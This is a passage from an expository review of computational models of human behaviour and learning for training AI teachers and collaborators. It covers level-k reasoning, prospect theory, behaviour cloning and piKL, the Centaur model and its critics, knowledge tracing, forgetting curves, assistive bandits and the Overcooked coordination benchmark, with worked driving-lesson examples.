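A level-3 driver would yield again. The prediction therefore reverses with each level, and an instructor who misjudges the pupil's level by one predicts the opposite of what the pupil does. Two level-2 drivers crash, since each expects the other to yield. The predictions also depend on the starting rule for level-0 drivers. If they yield more than nine times in ten, level-1 drivers drive on and the predictions for all higher levels reverse. The theory doesn't specify which starting rule or level describes a given person, so the designer needs data for both.

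Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model a person and a robot at successive levels of reasoning. The level-0 person is Boltzmann-rational and acts as if alone. The level-1 robot infers the goal from that person's actions, and the level-2 person chooses actions with the robot's inference in mind. Suppose the two are building a shape from four blocks, two are already stacked, and the person wants either a square or an upright L. The next block must go at the side for the square, but it can go at the side or on top for the L. A level-0 person who wants the L has no preference, while a level-2 person will put the block on top, because a block at the side could lead the robot to infer the square. The level-2 model can therefore represent a pupil who acts partly to show the instructor something, which the level-0 model cannot.

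### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes how people judge risky options. They published a revised form, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. Its inputs are the possible outcomes of each option, their probabilities and a reference point $r$ that separates gains from losses. An outcome $o$ has the subjective value

$$v(o) = \begin{cases} (o-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } o \ge r \\ -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88} & \text{if } o < r \end{cases}$$

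The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent 0.88 makes each further unit matter a little less. People also distort probabilities, with one formula for gains and another for losses:

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\bigl(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\bigr)^{1/0.61}}, \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\bigl(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\bigr)^{1/0.69}}$$

A 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99 per cent chance gets about 0.91. When a bet has several gains or several losses, the cumulative version applies these formulas to the chance of doing at least as well as each gain or at least as badly as each loss. When a bet has one gain and one loss, the formulas apply directly to the probability of each.

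Consider an even bet of plus or minus 10, with the reference point at zero. Its expected value is 0. The gain has the subjective value $10^{0.88} \approx 7.59$ and the loss $-2.25 \times 7.59 \approx -17.07$. The weights are $w^+(0.5) \approx 0.421$ and $w^-(0.5) \approx 0.454$, so the bet is worth

$$0.421 \times 7.59 - 0.454 \times 17.07 \approx -4.6$$

The person declines, and would go on declining until the possible gain reached about 27.

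Changing the reference point can reverse this choice. Someone who had already counted on receiving 10 sees refusing the bet as a certain loss of 10, worth −17.1. The bet now offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 20, worth about −14.3, so they accept it. Waldner and colleagues suggest that drivers may likewise accept different risks when they are "avoiding being late" than when they are "gaining time".

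The theory does not specify the reference point, so a designer who can choose it freely can explain almost any single decision afterwards. The theory also gives each option a value but not a probability of being chosen, so designers often use its values in place of $Q$ in the Boltzmann formula. It does not describe how people learn, plan or explore.

### Prospect-theory players against reward maximisers

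Waldner and colleagues asked what happens when prospect-theory players meet ordinary learning agents. No real people took part: every "human" in the study is a program that uses the formulas and parameters above. The programs were of three types:

- The AI agent uses Q-learning to maximise its average reward.
- The "learning human" learns values for its actions in much the same way, then converts them with prospect theory before it chooses.
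- The "aware human" knows the payoffs from the start and does not learn. For each of its own actions it assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and it picks the action with the best result.

They paired these types in seven two-player games with two actions per player, for 50,000 steps per run. In one version the learners had no memory of earlier rounds, and in the other they remembered the last two. The reference point followed the player's own recent payoffs, the opponent's recent payoffs, or the value the player expected.

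Two aware humans who played Chicken drove on and lost 10 each in every round. Their decision rule explains this, because each player assumes that the other will see its move and yield. An expected-value player with the same rule would crash too, so the result is not a finding about human psychology. The same rule explains why two aware humans failed to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to attend an event together but prefer different events. Both insisted on their own favourite and earned nothing.

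The learning human shows more of prospect theory's own effects. In Battle of the Sexes without memory, when the reference point followed recent payoffs, it mostly gave in to a learning opponent, but one time in ten it went to its own favourite alone and got no reward. Both of its learned values were far above the reference point, where the value curve is flatter, so the better action seemed only slightly better. In Stag Hunt, where players can cooperate for a high reward or take a smaller safe one, loss aversion did not make players cautious. Without memory, two AI agents always took the safe reward, while two learning humans cooperated under two of the three reference points.

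The effect on choices varied widely. In Ochs' game, a lopsided version of Matching Pennies, the prospect-theory conversion changed nearly half of the choices under two of the reference points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it changed almost none, and most pairs ended in mutual defection. In Matching Pennies with memory, some learning humans chose one side nine times in ten instead of splitting their choices evenly, as they would at equilibrium. Both players' rewards still stayed about equal.

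One result is weaker than Waldner and colleagues suggest. They ran a game that theorists designed to have no equilibrium for players with such preferences, and took the players' failure to find the standard equilibrium as confirmation. The AI agents, which have ordinary preferences, also failed to find it, so the learning algorithm may be the cause.

No type of player had a consistent advantage. Waldner and colleagues say they do not aim to predict how people and AI systems will behave. The parameters also come from people's choices between gambles, but the learning human applied them to values that build up during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every payoff lies between −3 and 0, yet some reference points rose above 20 or fell below −30. It is not known whether real people would show any of these patterns against a learning machine.

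### Copying recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning uses no theory of what people want. The designer records $N$ situations $s_i$ with the actions $a_i$ that people took, and trains a neural network to give those actions a high probability:

$$\min_{\phi}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This quantity is the cross-entropy from the Minecraft study. Laidlaw and colleagues trained such models on their recordings of people building, alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The network trained on all the sessions had a cross-entropy of 1.89, far better than the Boltzmann-like agent's.

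The cloned player, however, had completed only 41 per cent of a house after ten minutes of building on its own, compared with 80 per cent for people. Small errors add up over a long task. If a model acts as a person would at 99 per cent of steps, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. After an error, it may face a situation that isn't in the recordings and so have nothing to copy. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb, for instance, may have no example of how to steer back.

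A cloned model also learns only the reactions to a machine that appear in its recordings. In Minecraft, a model trained on people building alone scored 2.15 at predicting people with a helper, while one trained on sessions with a helper scored 2.06. That gap is small, but it could be larger when predicting a pupil whose car starts braking by itself.

piKL, a method that Jacob and colleagues published in 2022, corrects the copy with computed values. It looks for a policy that earns a high value and stays close to the imitated policy $\tau$:

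$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\tau(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly imitation counts. The solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\bigl(Q(s,a)/\lambda\bigr)$$

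Suppose recorded pupils braked at 30 per cent of quiet give-way lines, and braking is again worth 2 and rolling through 1. With $\lambda = 10$ the model brakes with probability 0.32, close to the recorded rate. With $\lambda = 1$ the probability is 0.54, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ it is 0.96. If the imitated policy gives every action the same probability, piKL reduces to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Otherwise the model keeps the recorded habits, including bad ones, unless the values strongly favour other actions. If the imitated policy gives an action zero probability, so does piKL, however high the action's value.

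Laidlaw and colleagues implemented piKL with a tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and uses the cloned policy to decide which to explore. They also tested AlphaZero, a search method that uses no human data, as a model of people. The table gives the cross-entropy on people building alone and the share of a house completed.

| Model | Cross-entropy | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
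|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-like agent | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

piKL gives up a little accuracy on single actions and comes much closer to the pace of real people. For a simulator that must run through whole lessons the pace probably matters more, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a piKL model to train their assistant. piKL needs a reward that a computer can calculate, though. In Minecraft that is the number of blocks still out of place, but for a good driving lesson nobody has such a count.

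### Centaur

All these models need either values or recordings for the task at hand. Centaur is meant to be a single model for any experiment that can be described in text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The tasks include gambling on machines with unknown payouts, remembering items and planning several steps ahead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts to predict the participants' responses. The model takes the text of the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next response.

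Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average cross-entropy on their responses was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of specialised cognitive models. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the actual response, and the specialised models about 0.57. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up an individual's tendencies from their earlier choices.

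It also did well on some experiments outside its training data. It had trained on a planning task about spaceships, and when the story was changed to magic carpets, it scored 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. On a gambling task with three options, it scored 0.42 against 0.98, although it had trained only on versions with two options or more than three. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play one gambling task by itself, with its own choices as the history, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people.

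Critics have questioned what these scores measure. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, and Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four. When they left only the list of past choices, Centaur outperformed them on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical regularities, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and does not understand the task.

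The misleading instruction is not a decisive test, because the transcript below it shows a participant who presses other keys, and a good predictor should rely on the transcript. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it does use the context. But the result for the bare list of choices is a serious problem for simulating pupils. A model that predicts a pupil from the pattern of earlier answers may be accurate while the lesson stays the same, but it can't be trusted to predict what the pupil will do after the teacher changes the rules, which is what the teacher needs to know.

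In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur's predictions and its simulated behaviour separately, and concluded that it does not yet do for the mind what AlphaFold did for protein structure. A model can predict each next choice well from a real person's history and still go wrong when it has to build on its own earlier choices, as cloned players do in Minecraft.

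*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanisms and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed slightly. The missing mechanism matters less to an engineer who needs a simulated pupil than to a psychologist, but the implausible behaviour matters to both, because an AI teacher in training will try lessons that no experimenter ever ran.

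Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these papers as of October 2026, although Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. The original paper does present Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and leaves the theory to later work. It also acknowledges that the data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations, and lack information such as participants' age and personality.

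Centaur may still help researchers find simpler models. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using four expert ratings. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple rule did not, and used them to revise the rule. The revised rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates this kind of work. Language-model agents developed theories from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and the paper reports that such theories can generalise to real people.

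In the same paper, Centaur took roughly 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor to simulate fifty experiments, each with 25 participants making about 96 choices, or about 120,000 choices in total. At that rate, ten million choices, a moderate number for reinforcement learning, would take about 2,000 hours. A small cloned network needs far less computation, so Centaur is currently better suited to testing a teacher than to training one.

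### Choosing a model

No study has compared all of these models on one task, so the table combines results from different settings with what the formulas allow.

| Model | Data needed | Accuracy in new situations | A person who reacts to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Values for the task, and some behaviour to set $\beta$ | Applies wherever values exist, but predicted builders in Minecraft badly | Responds to what the machine has done; does not anticipate it |
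| Level-k reasoning | Payoffs, a level-0 rule and the person's level | Applies to any game with known payoffs; an error of one level can reverse the prediction | Anticipates the machine's response |
| Prospect theory | Outcomes, probabilities and a reference point | Covers risky choices only, and depends on the reference point | Only through the probabilities of the machine's actions |
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings of people doing the task | Good near the recordings, poor after errors lead away from them | Only reactions that the recordings contain |
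| piKL | Recordings and a computable reward | Planning partly makes up for gaps in the recordings | Recorded reactions, plus planned ones if the search includes the machine |
| Centaur | A description in words; its training used 10 million choices | Good on several new experiments, doubtful when instructions change | Untested with a machine that adapts to the person |

Designers can combine the models. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the Boltzmann formula for the human levels of their ladder, and a piKL model could take its values from prospect theory. piKL is a reasonable first choice for a driving instructor with a few dozen recorded lessons and a workable measure of safe driving. If pupils might leave the braking to the car on purpose, the model also has to represent the pupil as anticipating the instructor, as in level-k reasoning. In either case, $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the level describe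 a pupil at one moment, so the instructor has to revise them as the pupil learns.

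## Models of how people learn and forget

An AI teacher's objective counts only what the pupil does after the lessons end. If the modelled pupil never changes, every course of lessons earns the same score, so the teacher needs a learning model to choose between courses. In a POMDP that includes the pupil's internal state, the learning model specifies how that state changes from one step to the next.

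### The person as a reinforcement learner

The simplest learning model treats the person as a reinforcement learner. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) illustrates it with repeated choices between slot machines. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the reward, as in Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$, and the person makes the next choice by the Boltzmann formula. The designer fits the model by searching for the learning rate $\eta$ and rationality parameter $\beta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a pupil tries a new way of reversing into a parking space, which has an initial value of 0, and each success gives a reward of 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value rises to 0.1 after one success and 0.19 after two, compared with 0.5 and 0.75 when $\eta = 0.5$.

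Wilson and Collins tested whether such a fit recovers a learner's true parameters. They simulated 1,000 learners with known parameters, each making 1,000 choices between a machine that paid out 20 per cent of the time and one that paid out 80 per cent, and fitted the model to those choices. The fitted parameters matched the true ones fairly well, and most closely when $\beta$ was between 1 and 10. Someone who chooses almost at random reveals little about what they have learned, a problem that *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* also reports. A driving pupil would also provide much less data than these simulated learners, because they reverse into a parking space far fewer than 1,000 times during a course.

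With fewer or more uniform data, the two parameters trade off against each other. Suppose one pupil has $\eta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10$, another has $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, and both choose between a method that always works and an alternative whose value stays at 0. After one success, both pick the working method with probability 0.62. After two, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.72, and they never differ by more than about two percentage points, because the first pupil learns half as fast but acts more consistently on what they know. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports this trade-off in a task with fully predictable feedback. The experimenters gave up on estimating both parameters and fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone.

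A fitted learning rate can also reflect processes other than reinforcement learning. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) re-analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of whom had to learn which of three actions was correct for each of two to six pictures. With few pictures, people avoided actions that had already turned out wrong. With six, people in most datasets no longer avoided them, although a standard reinforcement learner would. The model that fitted best combined a fast working memory, which forgets and has limited capacity, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong. Collins points out that working memory can look like a high learning rate, and that a tendency to repeat choices can look like learning more from success than from failure. Careful designs can separate some of these effects.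 *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* recovered the parameters used in its simulations, with correlations between true and recovered values of 0.75 to 0.98.

The distinction matters to an instructor who lets a pupil make harmless mistakes. A reinforcement learner would become less likely to repeat them. But if Collins's result carries over to driving, a pupil with too much to attend to would become more likely to repeat them, so the instructor should simplify the task first.

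*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested how well standard reinforcement learning models predict human behaviour, using over 600,000 choices by 862 people among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best such model predicted 60.6 per cent of new participants' choices, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A recurrent neural network, which can carry a richer memory of past trials, predicted 68.3 per cent. Replacing the reinforcement learning model's equations with flexible networks while keeping its structure raised its accuracy only to 60.8 per cent. The weakness therefore seems to lie in summarising the past as one value per option, rather than in the update formula.

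A person's learning rate is not fixed either. In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, how fast people learned from rewards depended on the context. A rate fitted to a student's parking lessons may therefore be wrong for their motorway lessons.

### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs often need to know only whether a pupil has mastered a skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, treats mastery as a hidden state with two values, mastered or not. It has four parameters:

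- $L$, the probability that the pupil has already mastered the skill
- $G$, the probability of guessing right without mastery
- $S$, the probability of slipping, which means going wrong despite mastery
- $T$, the probability of moving from non-mastery to mastery at each practice opportunity

After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of mastery $L'$:

$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)\,G}$$

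After a wrong answer it is

$$L' = \frac{L\,S}{L\,S + (1-L)(1-G)}$$

In either case the pupil may also have learned from the attempt, so the probability for the next question is

$$L_{\text{next}} = L' + (1-L')\,T$$

Suppose an instructor asks a pupil who has priority at a junction, and the probabilities are $L = 0.30$ for mastery, $G = 0.20$ for a lucky guess, $S = 0.10$ for a slip and $T = 0.15$ for learning the rule at this step. The probability that the pupil has mastered the rule and answers correctly is $0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$, and the probability that the pupil hasn't mastered it but guesses correctly is $0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.14$. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of mastery to $0.27/0.41 \approx 0.66$, and the learning step raises it to $0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.15 \approx 0.71$. A wrong answer would lower it to about 0.05, and the learning step would then raise it to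 0.19. After three correct answers in a row, the probability of mastery is about 0.99, above the 0.95 threshold at which many tutoring programs move on to the next skill.

The model needs very little computation, and its output is a POMDP belief, so a planner can use it directly. In the standard version, $T$ is the same whatever the teacher does. A teacher choosing between a demonstration and an exercise needs a separate value of $T$ for each. The two-state description also suits learning a priority rule better than learning clutch control, which improves gradually. The standard version also assumes that a pupil who has mastered a skill never loses it.

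### Forgetting and the time for review

A forgetting curve gives the probability that someone still remembers something after a delay. One common form is

$$p(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}$$

where $\Delta$ is the time since the last practice and $h$ is the half-life, the delay after which the probability of recall has fallen to one half. With a half-life of two days, a pupil recalls a rule with probability 0.71 after one day, 0.5 after two and 0.125 after six.

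A designer can add forgetting to knowledge tracing as a daily probability of losing mastery. If this is 3 per cent, a skill's estimated probability of mastery falls from 0.99 to below the threshold of 0.95 within two days, and to about 0.80 after a week. Without forgetting, the program would have stopped teaching the skill permanently. The best of the reinforcement learning models that Eckstein and colleagues compared also has a forgetting term, which gradually returns the values of unchosen options to their starting points.

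To choose the time of a review, the teacher also needs to know what a review does to the half-life. Suppose that recalling something lengthens the half-life more when the memory was closer to being lost, that a successful review multiplies it by $1 + 4(1-p)$, and that a failed review leaves it unchanged. The expected gain is then

$$4\,p\,(1-p)\,h$$

which is greatest at $p = 0.5$, exactly one half-life after the last practice. With a half-life of two days, a review after one day adds 1.7 days on average, a review after two days adds 2, and a review after six days adds 0.9, because by then the pupil has usually forgotten. If the review on day two succeeds, the half-life becomes six days, so the best time for the next one is six days later, and after another success eighteen.

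The exact figure of one half depends on the assumed formula. The best time would come earlier if even immediate repetition lengthened the half-life, or if the pupil used the skill in traffic between lessons, where forgetting it could cause a crash.

### Inferring how an internal model changes

Each of these models fixes in advance what form learning takes. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead infer the form from behaviour. In their main example, a person steers a robot arm that drifts to one side. The person has an internal model $\theta_H$, a set of numbers that describe how they think the arm responds, and this model changes as they watch the arm move. A neural network $f_\phi$ predicts the change from what the person has seen and done:

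$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_\phi\bigl(\theta_H^0,\ x^{0:t+1},\ u_H^{0:t}\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm and $u_H$ is the person's command. Nobody can observe $\theta_H$, so Tian and colleagues train the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational given their current internal model. Every change in $\theta_H$ changes the person's policy, and recomputing that policy at every step would take too long. Tian and colleagues therefore approximate the arm's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives an explicit formula for the policy.

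The robot then plans in a Markov decision process whose state includes the predicted internal model. Its reward is

$$-\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ describes how the arm really responds and $u$ is the executed command, an equal mix of the person's and the robot's. The first term rewards the robot for correcting the person's internal model, and the second penalises it for interfering. With simulated learners, this robot taught almost as well as one that knew the true learning rule, and much faster than practice alone. It usually stopped intervening once the learner's model was accurate.

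In other simulations, the person knew how the arm worked but wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full. A robot that assumed people never change pushed back weakly for a while, then carried out the person's commands. A robot with the learning model pushed harder at the start, and the person switched to the empty tray. This robot's reward covered only the task and the amount of interference, so its influence on the person's goal emerged from planning.

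For the user study, Tian and colleagues first recorded 12 people learning to control a real robot arm without help, and fitted one learning model to all of them. Another 10 people then steered the arm past four points on a table by moving a finger in front of a webcam. Each person made three attempts of about a minute with active teaching and three without, on arms that drifted in different directions. The teaching robot at first exaggerated the drift, making it easier to notice. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$), but they did not feel that they performed better ($p = 0.689$) or understood the arm better ($p = 0.299$).

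The result is encouraging but narrow. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and Tian and colleagues measured the participants' commands while the robot was still blending in its own. They report no later test without the robot, though a teacher's objective requires one. They also warn that if the choice model omits a human bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network will compensate by learning the wrong dynamics, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) object to the strong assumptions in such models, and built a driving coach with no explicit model of learning.

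### People who are still discovering what they like

A pupil's preferences can change with experience too. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to find out what they like by trying it. In each round the person requests one of several options. The robot sees the request and chooses an option, possibly a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees. An instructor is in the robot's position when a pupil asks for a town, motorway or night lesson without yet knowing which they enjoy.

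If the pupil already knew which lesson they preferred, the instructor could give the lesson the pupil has requested most often and would make only a limited number of mistakes in expectation. If the pupil is still learning what they prefer, the same rule can fail permanently. When the first town lesson happens to go well, the pupil asks for another, the instructor provides it, and the growing count of requests seems to confirm the preference. Neither may ever find out that the pupil would have preferred the motorway. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far. The robot keeps retrying every option, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follows the most frequent request.

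They also found that people who learn better alone are not always easier to help. A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. This strategy works poorly alone because a single unlucky result makes the person leave the best option. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last round was a success, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2.

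The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped five kinds of simulated learner.

| Learner | Robot with the correct learning model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
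| Favours options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans its exploration almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person already knew what they liked did harm in four of five cases. A wrong learning model could also do harm, and in the top row only the correct one helped the learner. The loss in the bottom row occurred because the robot's training was approximate and the learner had little to gain. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), a follow-up, extends the model to people who avoid risky options and presents an algorithm that removes the effect of this bias from the team's choices.

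All of these people are simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that research into how people actually learn in such tasks is needed. The robot is also an assistant rather than a teacher, because its score counts only rewards received while it is choosing. When Chan and colleagues let it act first in each round, however, it did one thing a good teacher does and spent the early rounds showing the person all the options. It then watched what they chose, and only after that chose for them.

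### A teacher and students who adapt to each other

The person in the assistive bandit learns, but does not ask the robot anything. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulates students who can ask their teacher questions. In a task resembling the game Guess Who?, a group of 30 students must identify a target from 15 yes-or-no features, which the teacher announces one at a time. Each of the three types of student is blind to five features, and about 90 per cent of the students in every group are of one type. The teacher does not know which features each student can see, so after each announcement it asks one random student whether they could use the feature. An adaptive teacher keeps a running estimate for each group and feature and carries it over from one target to the next.

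Balzan and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three groups each. The results below are for teachers who had already taught 40 targets.

| Method | Students who succeeded | Groups in which everyone succeeded | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher announces, without adapting | 81% | 72 of 300 | – |
| Adaptive teacher announces | 91% | 40 of 300 | – |
| Adaptive teacher who then announces the remaining features | 100% | 300 of 300 | 11.88 |
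| Students ask | 100% | 300 of 300 | 10.07 |
| Teacher and students alternate, without adapting | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.72 |
| Adaptive teacher, and students ask | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.12 |

Adaptation alone raised the average but left more groups with at least one student behind. The teacher's estimates came mostly from the majority type, and it stopped once a typical student should have known the answer. By then, 99 per cent of the majority had succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the others. Letting students ask questions fixed this. Having the teacher continue through the list also fixed it but took longer. Combining adaptation with questions is therefore faster, but only if the teacher has experience with the groups. With a teacher new to the groups, the combination took 10.03 steps, compared with 9.35 for plain alternation.

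The students adapt only their beliefs. Their rule for choosing questions never changes, and they do not forget, misunderstand or lose interest. Balzan and colleagues used no human data and describe the work as a proof of concept.

### One record, several possible learners

To use any of these models, a designer has to work out what kind of learner produced the data. Suppose a pupil checks the mirror at four out of ten junctions at the start of each of five weekly driving lessons. At least three kinds of learner could produce this record. A slow learner has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring the habit in each lesson, which would raise the rate from 40 to 42 per cent over the five weeks, too little to detect with ten junctions per lesson. A forgetful learner reaches 80 per cent by the end of each lesson and loses half of that during the week. An unmotivated learner already knows how to check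 the mirror but makes the effort only four times in ten.

A slow learner needs more practice or a better explanation, a forgetful one needs shorter gaps between lessons, and an unmotivated one needs a reason to care. A teacher can quickly tell them apart by taking different measurements rather than collecting more records of the same kind.

| Pupil | Start of lesson | End of lesson | Start of lesson, with an examiner in the car |
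|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Forgetful | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Unmotivated | 40% | 40% | close to 100% |

Knowledge tracing has a similar ambiguity. A class with prior mastery of 0.30 and a guessing rate of 0.20 has the same average score on every question as a class with no prior mastery and a guessing rate of 0.41, if the other parameters are as before. Both start at 41 per cent correct and reach 48 per cent on the next question. A designer who fits only the class average cannot tell the two classes apart, but their pupils' individual sequences of answers differ. In the first class, 29 per cent of pupils get the first two questions right, compared with 20 per cent in the second.

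Wilson and Collins recommend simulating every candidate model before collecting data, to check that the planned experiment can distinguish them. They include a model of a participant who presses buttons at random, so that fitting can identify people who have stopped trying. These checks cover only explanations that the designer has thought of. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted incomplete learning models to simulated data and found that the models could pass the standard tests of fit and still give biased parameter estimates. If a designer leaves out motivation, the model may fit well but give a low learning rate, and the instructor will drill a pupil who already knows how to check the mirror.

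## Training agents to work with people they have not met

An AI teacher can practise with a model of a pupil for millions of steps, but it then has to teach a person it has never practised with. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practising together first. Researchers have studied it mostly in a cooking game, and since 2021 they have disagreed about whether the training needs recordings of people.

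### Opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play comes with a guarantee. Let $V(\pi,\mu)$ be the agent's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the other player follows $\mu$. An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ secures the value

$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} V(\pi, \mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(\pi^*, \mu) \ge v \ \text{ for every } \mu$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, if self-play reaches the minimax policy $\pi^*$, the agent averages at least the value of the game, $v$, however oddly a human opponent plays. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues) illustrates this with a small game in which the agent picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake.

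With a shared reward, the agent has no such guaranteed minimum. In their matching cooperative example, the agent picks the branch that gives a reward of 8 if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest reward in the game.

An agent trained by self-play can fail with a new partner even if the partner makes no mistake. Suppose two cars meet on a wide track with no markings. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they block each other. If self-play settles on the left, the agent always passes its own copy but never passes a person who always keeps right, although keeping right is just as good. Which equilibrium self-play finds matters a great deal in a cooperative game like this one. It doesn't matter in a zero-sum game, because each equilibrium secures the same value against any opponent. An arbitrary choice like keeping left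 is called a convention, and some conventions are stranger. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

### A kitchen for two

To study the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. There are five kitchens:

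- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a different job that they can do faster.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless both go the same way round.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks, so that one must hand over the ingredients and the other must cook.
- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop, where passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around.

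In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents learned to use only the top pot, but people use both. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected traffic in one direction and kept walking into a person until the person gave way.

An agent can also fail by expecting its partner to act optimally. Suppose a person stands near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup. The person reaches for a dish instead, as most people would. An agent that assumes an optimal partner also goes for a dish, so neither of them adds the onion.

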